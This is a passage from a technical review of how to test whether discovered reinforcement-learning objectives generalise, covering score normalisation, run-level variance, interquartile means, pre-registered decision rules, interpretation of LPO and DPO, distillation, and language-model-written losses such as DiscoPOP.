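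RL²'s result is harder to interpret. After training on the robot and the lander, it scored 2,218 and 283 on them, the latter almost as high as DDPG, but only 5 on the unseen hopper. It had trained for up to 100 million steps, more than eight times as many as MetaGenRL, so too little training is not the reason. What it learned on the first two tasks did not help on the hopper. However, other differences make the comparison with MetaGenRL unequal. Observations and actions were padded with zeros so that one network could handle every task, so the same input could be a joint angle in one task and something unrelated in another. RL²'s memory also lasted only two episodes, whereas MetaGenRL's fresh agents trained for a million steps.

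RL² scored only 289 on the hopper even after training on it. This is not evidence of overfitting, because an overfitted system does well in its training environments and badly elsewhere. RL² failed to learn the hopper, perhaps because the robot's much larger returns (RL² reached 5,180 there) dominated the average it was maximising. The score of 5 is therefore also weaker evidence of overfitting, since RL² had little ability on the hopper to lose. The lander gives better evidence, because RL² scored 283 with it in the training set and −479 without it.

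### Choosing the reference

Returns on different scales cannot be averaged directly. The usual solution is to normalise each score with two reference points:

$$z = \frac{\text{score} - \text{random}}{\text{reference} - \text{random}}$$

On the normalised scale, a random policy gets 0 and the reference gets 1. In the 12-press game, for example, rule B earns 0.5 at a delay of eight, but random pressing also earns 0.5, so rule B's normalised score is 0.

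Within one environment, changing the reference never changes which of two agents is ahead (provided the reference beats random play). It can change their order in an average. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) lists Atari scores for two agents, MuZero and Dreamer, along with scores for random play, a professional gamer and the human record. Here are two of the games, normalised both ways:

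| | MuZero, gamer = 1 | Dreamer, gamer = 1 | MuZero, record = 1 | Dreamer, record = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 12.1 | 2.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Battle Zone | 4.7 | 12.0 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Mean | 8.4 | 7.1 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

MuZero beats Dreamer with the human gamer as the reference for normalizing scores, but loses to it on the same game scores with the human record as the reference. Normalization divides by the reference's lead over random play, so changing the reference changes how much a point in each game counts. A point in Beam Rider counts about 2.1 times as much as a point in Battle Zone with the gamer as reference, but 0.8 times as much with the record.

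*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) recommends normalising by the record and capping scores at 1, so that no game can dominate the average. Capping makes sense when the reference score is very high, but capping the gamer-normalised scores above would put both agents at 1 and hide the difference between them.

A natural way to normalise a discovered objective's score is to divide it by the score of an equally tuned handwritten algorithm, so that 1 means the two did equally well. But if the handwritten algorithm barely learns in some environment, the denominator is tiny and that environment dominates the mean. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) found that a few tasks strongly influenced the mean of PPO-normalised scores on Procgen, and recommends normalising with estimates of each task's minimum and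 maximum score instead.

If the reference does worse than random play, the formula can give worse agents higher scores. With random play at 0 and the reference at −10, an agent that scores −30 gets a normalised score of 3. *Absolute Policy Optimization* (2023) inverts the fraction when both the agent and the reference score below random, but acknowledges that the result is still wrong when only the reference does. It seems safer to report such an environment separately, in raw returns.

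Scaling scores by an environment's minimum and maximum can also mislead. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) gives an example with two environments. Scores range from −100 to 10 in the first, where random play gets about 0, and from 10 to 1,000 in the second, where random play gets about 20. After scaling, random play gets 0.91 in the first and 0.01 in the second, so almost any algorithm would look good in the first environment and poor in the second.

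Another option is to use the best and worst scores among the compared algorithms as the two reference points. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced Atari as a benchmark, warns that this gives no sense of absolute performance. On Venture, one algorithm got a perfect 1.0 even though no algorithm came close to a human score.

The reference scores also have to change with the environment. When Luo multiplied the rewards in a task by a constant, he multiplied the random and optimal reference scores by it too. Suppose random play earns 0.2 and the best policy earns 1, and the tester multiplies rewards by 100. An agent that then earns 60 has a normalised score of $(60-20)/(100-20) = 0.5$. With the old reference scores, its normalised score would be about 75, and a test of sensitivity to reward scale would be meaningless.

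### Discovery runs, agents and environments

Of the MetaGenRL agents that got stuck on the lander, one never recovered. Kirsch and colleagues show that removing the worst four of 12 runs raises the mean and greatly reduces the variance. They are open about this, but it isn't a valid estimate of performance, because a user of the method would get the bad runs too. The 12 runs used only six losses, so the failures could mean that the meta-learner is unreliable and produced a couple of bad losses, or that learning is unreliable even with a good loss. When Kirsch and colleagues tested only the best loss from discovery on the lander, the variance fell a lot, which suggests that the losses differed in quality.

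These two kinds of variation need separate terms. Let $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ be the standard deviation of the true quality of objectives from different discovery runs, and $\sigma_{\text{agent}}$ the standard deviation between fresh agents that train with the same objective. With $R$ discovery runs and $n$ agents for each, the standard error of the mean score in one environment is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{agent}}^2}{Rn}}$$

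Suppose the standard deviations are 0.3 between runs and 0.2 between agents, in normalised units. Ten agents from one run give

$$\sqrt{0.09 + \tfrac{0.04}{10}} \approx 0.31$$

while two agents from each of five runs give

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{0.09}{5} + \tfrac{0.04}{10}} \approx 0.15$$

Both designs train ten agents, but using several runs instead of one halves the standard error. With one run, the error would stay at 0.30 even with a million agents. The single-run design is dangerous because this problem isn't visible in the data. A researcher who treated the ten agents as independent would calculate a standard error of $0.2/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.06$, about a fifth of the true figure.

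All of this applies to claims about the method, and a single discovery run like Gaspard's provides very little evidence for those. For a claim about one particular frozen objective, the variation between runs is irrelevant, so the figure of 0.06 from ten agents is correct.

Environments are another source of variation. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) measured how much they matter for ordinary agents in a small grid world. He trained 30 networks with a memory and 30 without, tested each on 64 maps, and then repeated the tests three times with the weights fixed. This let him separate the variation due to training runs, maps, and chance in the test episodes. Detecting a true difference of 10 percentage points in success on those maps takes about 11 pairs of runs, and detecting a difference of 5 points takes 43.

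Claims about new maps are much harder to support. To estimate the difference between the networks to within 5 points, he needed 21 pairs of runs for the same 64 maps, but 178 for maps in general. He could not estimate the memory-free network's own success rate on maps in general that precisely with only 64 maps. The variance between maps was 0.0911, so even unlimited runs would leave an uncertainty of $1.96\sqrt{0.0911/64} \approx 0.074$, or about 7 points either way. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 140 maps. The exact numbers are specific to this task, but the same arithmetic applies to tests of discovered objectives, which often use three or four held-out environments to support claims about environments in general.

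A few runs may not be enough to estimate the uncertainty in their results well. On two tasks in *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the uncertainty interval was wider with 20 runs than with three, because the three happened to give similar results.

An average score can also be far from the score of any individual run. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), agents trained with an evolved algorithm scored 2,887, 2.9 and 3.9 on a simulated pick-and-place task. The mean, 965, is not close to any of these scores. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran PPO and another handwritten algorithm 100 times on each of 59 control tasks and found that many of the score distributions were skewed or had two peaks. On one task, 30% of PPO's runs failed, and their scores fell outside one standard deviation of the mean.

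They point out that a confidence interval measures uncertainty about an average, so it shrinks as runs accumulate even if a third of the runs always fail. To show the spread between runs, they suggest the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, divided by the range of possible scores. With the 12 agents in a test like MetaGenRL's, plotting every agent would be simpler.

### The interquartile mean and the bootstrap

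Agarwal and colleagues wanted a way to summarize results across many tasks that works with few runs. They ran five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then drew small samples of those runs to see what a typical paper would have reported. The median score across games varied so much between samples that estimating it precisely would have taken 50 to 100 runs per game, while most papers had used three or five.

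They recommend the interquartile mean instead. The tester pools the normalised scores of all runs in all environments, discards the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. Suppose two agents in each of four environments score

$$0.1,\ 0.2 \quad|\quad 0.6,\ 0.9 \quad|\quad 1.0,\ 1.1 \quad|\quad 5.0,\ 7.0$$

The ordinary mean is about 2.0, mostly because of the last environment. The interquartile mean is $(0.6 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.1)/4 = 0.9$, which describes typical performance better.

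The interquartile mean has a serious drawback for testing generality, because in this example it discards the scores from the one environment where the objective fails. Those scores could fall to −3 and the result would still be 0.9. A fitted objective that works in three quarters of the test environments can therefore look as good as a general one. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall below a target such as 1.0. Here it is $(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.1)/8 = 0.275$, and most of it comes from the failed environment. When there are only a few held-out environments, the individual scores should be reported too.

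A stratified bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the interquartile mean. It resamples the runs in each environment separately, drawing as many as there were originally, with replacement, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the interquartile mean, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of these means form the interval. This worked well with ten runs per game, but with three the intervals were too narrow. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, still recommends both the interquartile mean and the stratified bootstrap.

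For discovered objectives, the program should first draw discovery runs, keeping each run's agents together across environments, and then draw agents within each run. Otherwise, ten agents from one objective count as ten independent pieces of evidence. The standard version also keeps the environments fixed, so its interval doesn't cover new ones. Drawing environments as well would extend the interval to new environments of the same kind, but with only four environments the result would be very rough.

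### Learning curves and final scores

You can't tell from a final score whether an objective trains agents slowly or has stopped working. With a delay of eight, for example, agents trained with rule A may still be improving when the training budget runs out, while those trained with rule B would never improve further, however long they trained. If both score 0.6 at that point, only their learning curves show the difference.

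Many researchers summarise a learning curve by the area under it, which reflects both how fast the agent learns and how good its final policy is. This area and the success rate can rank networks differently. When Reveron-Fonseca gave a memory-free network the time step as an extra input, it had a larger area under the curve than the network with a memory (0.62 against 0.60), but a lower success rate on new maps (91.7% against 95.0%). A tester should choose the main measure to suit the claim and report the other beside it.

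The highest score during training is a poor measure of performance because lucky fluctuations inflate it. Agarwal and colleagues found that one Atari algorithm had seemed better than another largely because its developers had used a protocol based on maximum scores. When Agarwal and colleagues applied that protocol to the other algorithm, it scored far higher than the first had.

Yes-or-no summaries are also unreliable. Reveron-Fonseca counted a task as acquired once success passed a threshold at two successive checks. When he replayed the saved networks with new random numbers, the classification changed for eight of the 30 networks with a memory. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of networks that acquire the task would take 93 pairs of runs, compared with 11 for a 10-point difference in final success.

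### Fixing the decision rule in advance

Researchers must choose the baseline, the reference, the summary, the budget and how to treat failed runs. If they choose after seeing the scores, they can usually find a combination that favours the objective, even without intending to cheat.

Before training the networks for his main comparison, Reveron-Fonseca wrote down that he would accept an advantage of memory only if it was at least 15 points, its interval lay above zero and its corrected p-value was below 0.05. He then tested the networks on a sealed set of new maps, which he opened once. The network with a memory led the one with the time step by 3.3 points (interval 0.9 to 6.0, p = 0.041). This advantage is significant by the usual standard, but under his rule it was "not supported" because it was far too small to be the effect he had set out to explain.

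Agarwal and colleagues would avoid significance tests altogether, because they turn a matter of degree into a yes or no. But someone eventually has to decide whether to believe that an objective is general, and setting a threshold on the effect size addresses much of their objection.

A decision rule for the claim that an objective handles a delay of eight steps could pass the claim if the whole 95% interval of the normalised score lies above 0.8, fail it if the whole interval lies below 0.8, and otherwise leave it undecided. If rule B scores above 0.2, the test is faulty and no verdict counts. The decision rule should also state that the average includes agents that crash or get stuck.

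The tester can then work out how many runs are necessary. With the standard deviations used above, two agents from each of five discovery runs give an interval of about 0.29 either side of the mean, so the result for a candidate that scores 0.9 would be inconclusive. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 either side takes 43 discovery runs for a claim about the method, or 16 agents for a claim about one frozen objective. Since discovery usually takes the most compute, I expect most groups will be able to support only the claim about one frozen objective, and they should word it that way.

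### Counting violations of a certificate

All these measures start from an agent's score. In June 2026, Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal proposed an alternative in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*. They argue that counting successes requires many test environments and doesn't show where an agent went wrong.

The method applies to a numbered series of tasks in which an agent must reach a goal without touching an obstacle. Only the starting point or the goal moves from one task to the next, by a fixed amount. A neural network learns a certificate $C(s, i)$, which assigns a number to each state $s$ in task $i$. Along successful demonstrations, the number should never be negative, should fall by at least some $\varepsilon$ at every step until the goal, and should be lower in each task than in the one before. It should be negative in unsafe states.

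If a certificate meets these conditions exactly, every demonstration must succeed. The number starts at $C(s_0, i)$ and can't go below zero, so the path has to reach the goal within about $C(s_0, i)/\varepsilon$ steps, and it can't pass through an unsafe state on the way.

A planner provides demonstrations for the first 4 or 5 tasks. The researchers then run each agent on 6 or 15 later tasks and count how often its path violates the conditions. Across simulated cars and robot arms, agents with fewer violations solved more of the unseen tasks. In some tests with obstacles, more than 90% of steps were violations.

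The proof covers the demonstrations, which come from the training tasks, but not the paths of new agents on new tasks. The network also only approximates the conditions. A violation on task 12 may therefore mean that the agent went wrong, or that the certificate, which was trained on five tasks, no longer gives sensible values. Running the planner on task 12 and checking its path for violations would help distinguish these cases.

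The agreement with success rates also follows partly from how violations are counted, because every step after a collision counts as a violation and a collision means the agent has failed the task. The tests without obstacles are therefore more informative. Even in those tests, an agent that succeeds by an unusual route may collect violations because it doesn't make progress as the planner did.

A more basic limitation for discovered objectives is that the method assumes all tasks share the same deterministic dynamics, so it covers roughly the differences between levels of one game. Each family of held-out environments would need a new certificate, with new demonstrations. The method also evaluates policies on tasks they haven't trained on, whereas testing a discovered objective means training a fresh agent in the held-out environment and measuring how well it learns there. The certificate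 could still help locate the states where agents trained with a failing objective go wrong. But a tester has to run the agents anyway, and their returns measure more directly whether the objective transferred.

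## Examining the learned objective itself

Returns show whether an objective worked in the environments where it was tried. Knowing what the objective computes makes it possible to predict where else it will work. For example, rule B credits each press with the reward three steps later, so a researcher who knows this can predict, without training an agent, that it will fail at a delay of four, eight or fifty steps. Such predictions still need testing with newly trained agents, because neural networks are easy to misread. A correct prediction about an untried environment supports the explanation behind it, and therefore the explanation's other predictions, much more than another good score would.

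When a learned objective is a neural network, it takes work to explain what it does. Kirsch and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether MetaGenRL's loss contains anything like the known techniques for reducing noise in updates, and call for methods of analysing learned losses. A tester can remove or disturb one of the objective's inputs, plot the objective's output for chosen inputs, or replace the network with a short formula and test the formula separately.

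### Removing an input

A tester can freeze the objective, replace one of its inputs with a constant or with values from another episode, and train fresh agents. If they do much worse, the objective relied on that input. Alternatively, the tester can rerun the discovery without the input, which shows whether a good objective needs it. The two tests can give different answers, because a frozen objective may rely heavily on the time step even though a new discovery run would find an equally good objective without it.

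Kirsch and colleagues repeated the discovery. They found losses on the running robot and the lunar lander with some inputs missing, then used these losses to train new agents on the running robot:

- Without the time step, discovery converged more slowly on the running robot, but the losses still trained agents well.
- Without either value estimate, agents made no meaningful progress.
- Without the next state's estimate but with the current state's, the losses still worked, and in some runs they did better than the full version.

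The last result makes sense because the loss processes experience backwards. By the time it reaches a step, it has already received the next state's value estimate and can retain it. The failure without value estimates is also mild evidence against complete memorisation, since a loss that pushed agents towards stored actions wouldn't need estimates of how well they were doing.

However, the running robot was one of the training environments, so the experiment can't show whether any input helps or harms transfer. Testing the same losses on the hopper would be more informative. If the losses without the time step transferred better than the full losses, the time step had probably allowed the full losses to encode structure specific to the training environments.

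Kirsch and colleagues did not try removing the reward or the chosen action, because they expected this to be disastrous for generalisation. For a test of generality, though, a disaster would be good news. An objective that still trained agents well in its training environments, with no information about reward, must have stored part of the solution. (In MetaGenRL, the tester would have to remove the value estimates as well, because the critic learns from reward.)

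### Plotting the response to chosen inputs

To see how a rule handles delay, a tester can give it a made-up episode with a single reward and record how much credit each action gets. Rule A would credit every press before the reward, while Rule B would credit only the action three steps before it. Plotting the credit for two episodes with the reward at different steps would be enough to reveal Rule B's fixed delay.

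For a learned loss, the equivalent of credit is how strongly the loss pushes the probability of each action up or down. A rule like LPG also receives the agent's own predictions, so the tester has to choose plausible values for those too, and a different choice may give a different plot. (DiscoRL's developers have analysed what their rule's predictions represent.)

The number of inputs limits how much plots can show. With two inputs, ten values each make 100 combinations, which fit in one heat map. The learned optimiser OPEN has 20 inputs, so ten values each would make $10^{20}$ combinations, and plots can show only a tiny part of what it does.

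### Evolving a drift function

LPO is the clearest example of a learned objective that people have interpreted. It replaces the part of PPO that limits policy changes and has only two underlying inputs. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) reports the discovery of LPO, explains what it does and gives a formula to replace it.

One input is the ratio $\rho$ between an action's probability under the new policy and under the old one, so $\rho = 1.2$ means that the action has become 20% more likely. The other is the action's advantage $A$, which here means how much more return the action should bring than the policy's average action in the same state. The policy maximises

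$$\mathbb{E}\big[\rho A - f(\rho, A)\big]$$

The first term favours actions with a positive advantage. The second, the drift function $f$, penalises changes to the policy. PPO's drift function is

$$f_{\text{PPO}} = \max\big(0,\; [\rho - \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)]\,A\big)$$

where "clip" forces $\rho$ into the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good action gets no further encouragement once its probability has risen by 20%, and a bad action gets no further discouragement once its probability has fallen by 20%.

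Many other drift functions are possible. *Mirror Learning* (2022) sets out the theory behind them. If a drift function $f$ is never negative, is zero when the policy hasn't changed, and has zero slope there, then every update improves the policy or leaves it equally good, and the policy converges to an optimal one. This guarantee assumes exact maximisation, which training a neural network only approximates. The guarantee also covers every valid drift function, however slowly agents learn with it, so it can't show whether a particular one is fitted to its training environment.

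Lu and colleagues built the conditions into a small network. All of its inputs are combinations of $1-\rho$, $\log\rho$ and $A$ that equal zero when $\rho = 1$, and the network has no constant terms, so its output is zero then too. A final step sets negative and very small positive outputs to zero. They also added PPO's drift function to the network's output, so the network could learn to add nothing if PPO's version were the best possible.

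They then evolved the network on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot in the Brax physics simulator. In each generation they made 32 variants of the network by adding random noise $z_i$ of size $\sigma$ to its parameters $\alpha$. They trained a new agent from scratch with each variant, for 30 million steps, and moved $\alpha$ towards the variants whose agents finished with the highest return $J$:

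$$\Delta\alpha \propto \frac{1}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\alpha + \sigma z_i)\, z_i$$

The run lasted 672 generations, which makes about 21,500 agents, and took two days on one machine with four graphics processors.

LPO's inputs rule out many kinds of fitting. The network doesn't receive rewards, observations or the time step, so it can't learn, for example, to expect a reward after three steps. Lu and colleagues also normalise the advantages in each batch of experience, which removes most of the effect of reward scale. But the network could still be fitted to how noisy the advantage estimates are on Ant, or to how many updates the surrounding code makes with each batch.

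### From heat map to formula

The researchers plotted the derivative of the policy's objective with respect to $\rho$ over a grid of ratios and advantages. Training raises an action's probability where the derivative is positive and lowers it where it is negative. The researchers found two main differences from PPO.

When an action looks bad and has already become much less likely, LPO pushes its probability back up, which keeps the agent from giving up on an action that may only look bad for now. Lu and colleagues call this rollback. When an action looks good, LPO keeps encouraging it beyond PPO's limit, but more and more weakly. It eventually stops pursuing the most extreme advantages, which may be errors by the critic. The researchers call this cautious optimism.

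The plots also showed sharp spikes near $\rho = 1$. The spikes did not appear in LPO-Zero, a version that the researchers evolved from scratch instead of from PPO, and adding them to the formula did not improve performance. Lu and colleagues therefore left them out, and suspect that they came from the design of the network. Comparing separate discovery runs like this helps show which features to take seriously. But LPO-Zero performed much worse than LPO overall, so a feature's absence from it is only weak evidence that the feature is unimportant.

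The formula, which they named Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO), keeps rollback and cautious optimism:

$$f_{\text{DPO}} = \begin{cases} \max\big(0,\; (\rho-1)A - 2\tanh\frac{(\rho-1)A}{2}\big) & \text{if } A \ge 0 \\[4pt] \max\big(0,\; A\log\rho - 0.6\tanh\frac{A\log\rho}{0.6}\big) & \text{if } A < 0 \end{cases}$$

Differentiating $\rho A - f$ gives the push that an action receives. Here are some values, with $\epsilon = 0.2$ for PPO:

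| Advantage | Ratio $\rho$ | Push under PPO | Push under DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.54 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.97 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 |

Once an action's probability has doubled, DPO pushes it up less if its advantage is 3 than if it is 1, which is the caution about extreme advantages. The last row shows rollback, where DPO stops suppressing an action and the push reverses. This happens sooner when the advantage is more negative. With an advantage of −1, the push reverses once the action's probability has fallen to about 56% of its old value, and with −2 it reverses at about 70%.

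Both features should make agents act more randomly. Lu and colleagues confirmed this on Ant, where agents trained with LPO or DPO acted more randomly throughout training than those trained with PPO. The formula also implies that, across other environments, DPO's lead over PPO should be largest where a good action looks bad at first, and should shrink or reverse where agents do best by committing early. A tester could check this with two grid worlds that differ only in whether the path to the goal starts with a small penalty.

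### How the network and the formula transferred

Lu and colleagues tested LPO and DPO on eight Brax tasks, only one of which, Ant, they had used in the discovery. Across ten agents per task, both beat PPO on most tasks. They took the settings from Brax's version of PPO and did not retune them for LPO or DPO, so tuning can't explain the advantage. These settings varied between tasks, so the tests also covered settings that were new to LPO. They then tested both on four MinAtar games, a very different suite, with settings they had tuned for PPO.

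DPO performed about as well as LPO, so rollback and cautious optimism are enough to produce LPO's performance on these tasks. This strongly supports the paper's interpretation of the network, since a much worse result would have meant that the plots had missed something important. But the match doesn't show that the two features are useful everywhere.

*Discovered Policy Optimisation* warns that LPO may be fitted to details of the code, since Brax's PPO makes many choices that favour running speed over efficient use of experience. *DPO Rebuttal*, an online draft of replies to the paper's reviewers, reports that DPO "did not work that well" with PPO's settings when it was rewritten in PyTorch, a different programming framework, and tested in the MuJoCo simulator. The draft suggests that more tuning might help, but that the discovery process had probably found an algorithm suited to one implementation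 and its test tasks.

The draft reports only one set of settings and no scores, so it doesn't settle whether the formula or the settings were at fault. It should still lower confidence in DPO's generality, because the seven held-out tasks share a simulator and a code base, and so can't reveal a dependence on either. A better test would run PPO and DPO in both implementations with equal tuning. If DPO outperformed PPO only in the original implementation, it would be fitted to that code.

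### Copies, formulas and proposals

Lu and colleagues wrote their formula by hand. Goldie and colleagues compared automatic ways of replacing a learned network. They applied these methods to LPO, LPG, the simple No Features optimiser and two versions of OPEN, one with memory and one without.

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The researchers generated artificial inputs instead of collecting them from environments, and trained the student to minimise its squared error. The student had either the same design as the teacher (same-size distillation) or layers half as wide (smaller distillation). They regularly used the student to train agents in the original training environments and kept the version that did best.

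Symbolic distillation instead combines and mutates mathematical expressions to find the formula that best matches the teacher. The researchers did not try it on LPG or on OPEN with a memory, because even a 20-step window of LPG's 19 inputs would require 380 variables.

They also used a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to write new algorithms without copying a teacher. The model started from a handwritten algorithm, proposed code, received its score and tried again. The researchers kept the proposal that scored best in training.

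LPO, No Features and the OPEN without a memory each came in two versions, one discovered on Ant and the other on four MinAtar games. The researchers tested them on ten environments: the MinAtar games, four Brax robots, a pole-balancing task and Craftax-Classic, a survival game. The OPEN with a memory was an already published optimiser trained on MinAtar, and LPG went from grid worlds to MinAtar. Goldie and colleagues normalised scores so that the original network's mean was 1 in each environment, then took interquartile means over 16 agents. The table shows how each replacement compared with the original:

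| Learned algorithm | Network copy | Formula copy | Language-model proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPO | Similar in training, often slightly better held-out | Similar to the network copies | Clearly worse in training, best held-out |
| No Features | Did not repair the version that failed on Ant; smaller copies could be worse | Weak; after MinAtar, produced invalid numbers when held-out | Best in both |
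| OPEN without memory | Same-size copy slightly better held-out after MinAtar; smaller copies could be worse | Failed | Failed |
| OPEN with memory | Poor | Not tried | Better held-out |
| LPG | Higher held-out average | Not tried | Not tried |

Because discovery takes a lot of compute, Goldie and colleagues ran it only once per learned algorithm and training set, so the small gains from distillation could easily disappear with another run. For LPG, they suggest that distillation reduced variance, but both distilled copies had wider confidence intervals than the original.

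They recommend trying same-size distillation on most learned networks, because it needs no new experience and sometimes helps. They advise against expecting better performance from symbolic distillation, although earlier work suggested that formulas should generalise better than networks.

The language model's success with LPO is less impressive than it looks. In the conversation that produced the function chosen for Ant, PPO's own drift function scored 0.970, and the winning proposal, the model's second attempt after its first crashed, scored 0.975. The new function is close to PPO's, so its good transfer is largely evidence that PPO transfers well. The proposal that beat the version of OPEN with a memory was similarly very close to Adam. It also used learning rates that the researchers had tuned for Adam separately in each test environment, an advantage that OPEN did not have. PPO and Adam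 also appear in language models' training data, which makes it harder to claim that the models discovered something.

Since Goldie and colleagues printed the formulas, a reader can compare them directly. The language model's function for Ant rolls back bad actions, as LPO does. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an action with an advantage of −1 whose probability has halved gets a push of about 0.97 upwards. The function for MinAtar is

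$$f = \max\big(0,\; A\,[\tfrac{x^2}{2} - \log(1 + \tfrac{x^2}{2})]\big), \qquad x = \frac{\log\rho}{\epsilon}$$

The part in square brackets is never negative, so $f$ is zero whenever the advantage is negative. It therefore doesn't limit how fast an agent can abandon a bad action. The two functions treat bad actions in opposite ways, although Goldie and colleagues describe them as very similar. Both transferred well, which suggests that rollback mattered little in these tests. Their performance should differ in an environment that penalizes abandoning an action too early.

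Reading a formula can also explain a failure. The symbolic copy of OPEN from Ant subtracts nearly the same small number from every parameter, whatever the current gradient is, and adds some noise. Past gradients only slightly change the size of the noise, so the optimiser can't learn anything.

### What copying removes

Distillation could improve transfer by removing details that fit the teacher to its training environments. A student usually learns the broad shape of a function before its small irregularities, and a smaller student may be unable to represent the irregularities at all. The artificial inputs are also more varied than those that agents produce in a few training environments. Goldie and colleagues think this smoothing helped LPG in particular, because its network has about 200,000 parameters, compared with about 1,000 for OPEN.

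Distillation could therefore be used to test for fitting. If a distilled copy does as well as the original in the training environments and better in held-out ones, the original probably contained fitted details that the copy lost. If the copy does worse in both, it is probably too crude, as the smaller copies of OPEN sometimes were. The tester should use separate validation environments to choose the best version of the copy, because choosing by training score, as Goldie and colleagues did, could favour a version that keeps the fitted details.

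Copying removes complicated details, but details fitted to the environments can be simple. Rule B, for example, is about as simple as a learning rule can be. Any competent student copying a network that had learned Rule B would learn the three-step delay too, and a search for formulas would return $c_t = r_{t+3}$ almost immediately. The formula would at least make the problem obvious, because it contains the 3. It is much harder to tell whether DPO's constants, 2 and 0.6, suit learning in general or only Brax. Lu and colleagues chose them to match LPO, so anything about Ant that shaped LPO's curves would also have shaped the constants.

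### Copies that differ where it matters

A copy can also match its teacher closely on average and still behave differently in a new environment. Suppose the copy's error is 1 on 1% of the sampled inputs and 0 on the rest, so its mean squared error is 0.01. If a new environment produces those rare inputs half the time, the mean squared error there is 0.5. For LPO, this could happen if the samples contained few large ratios but agents in the new environment changed their policies quickly enough to produce many.

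Errors can also accumulate during training. A slightly different update leads to a slightly different policy, which collects different experience and so changes the objective's inputs. This was a serious problem for the version of OPEN with a memory. It keeps its memory throughout an agent's training, which can take tens of thousands of steps, but Goldie and colleagues could train students only on sequences of 20 or 100 steps. The students performed poorly, and the researchers conclude that copying OPEN over a full training run is too hard.

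A formula or copy is therefore a new objective that needs its own transfer test. Good scores for DPO do not show that LPO would also score well, and a flaw in a symbolic copy may not exist in the original network. To check whether the copy matches the original, a tester can record the inputs the original network receives while training agents in held-out environments, then compare both objectives' outputs on those inputs. If the outputs differ, an explanation based on the copy may not apply to the original in those environments.

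## Testing algorithms written by language models

A language model can write a learning objective directly as code, so testers can read it without first turning a neural network into a formula. As with any other discovered objective, they can freeze the code and train new agents with it. Finding environments that count as held out is much harder, because the model learned from a huge amount of text before the search began.

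### What the model read before the search

For an objective like LPG, whose search started from random weights, a tester can list the environments that supplied meta-gradients or guided the researchers' choices, and then test on others. A tester can't make such a list for an algorithm written by a language model, because the model's training text probably includes papers about the standard benchmarks, code for the algorithms that do best on them, and the settings those algorithms use. Even if the search never used Breakout, the algorithm may still be fitted to it through that text.

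The language model may reproduce a good algorithm that people have already published. If it writes PPO under another name, agents trained with it will learn well in many environments. The objective may then be general, but the search did not discover it.

The model may also use something from its training data that holds only for the benchmark. If that data described a suite of games whose rewards always come three steps after the action, the model could write rule B before any agent had trained. Rule B would pass a test on other games from that suite, even though the search had never run on them. None of the studies below measured how often either happens.

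### DiscoPOP

DiscoPOP, a loss from 2024, is an early example. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write losses for preference optimisation, which fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. In each pair, a person preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$. The losses depend on

$$\rho = \log\frac{p(y_w)\,/\,p_0(y_w)}{p(y_l)\,/\,p_0(y_l)}$$

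where $p(y)$ is the probability that the model now gives to answer $y$, and $p_0(y)$ is the probability it gave before this training. As the model shifts towards the preferred answer, $\rho$ rises. Training minimises the average of $f(\beta\rho)$, where $\beta$ is a constant. DPO, a handwritten method, uses $f(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z})$.

The search worked like this:

1. The prompt gave GPT-4 several known losses as code, with their scores.
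2. GPT-4 wrote a new loss.
3. A program checked that the code ran. If it failed, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again.
4. The program fine-tuned a model with the new loss and scored it on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions. GPT-4 marked the answers out of 10.
5. The new loss and its score went into the prompt for the next attempt.

After about 100 candidates, the researchers tested seven of the best on other tasks. These included AlpacaEval, which compares single answers with GPT-4's, and the summarisation of Reddit posts, for which they trained new models on other data. The table shows DPO and three of the seven:

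| Loss | MT-Bench, used in the search | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate against human-preferred summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.2% | 88.3% |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.7% | 84.7% |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.1% | 88.5% |
| LRML | 7.916 | 13.2% | 87.6% |

DBAQL had the highest score in the search but did worse than DPO on both of the other tasks. LRML came sixth of the seven in the search. Lu and colleagues chose LRML, which they called "DiscoPOP", after seeing the results on the held-out tasks, because of its performance there and its unusual shape. Since they used those results to select it, its scores on the held-out tasks probably overstate its performance a little.

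DiscoPOP also seems to be fitted to one setting. Its formula is

$$f(\beta\rho) = (1-w)\log(1+e^{-\beta\rho}) + w\,e^{-\beta\rho}, \qquad w = \sigma(\beta\rho/0.05)$$

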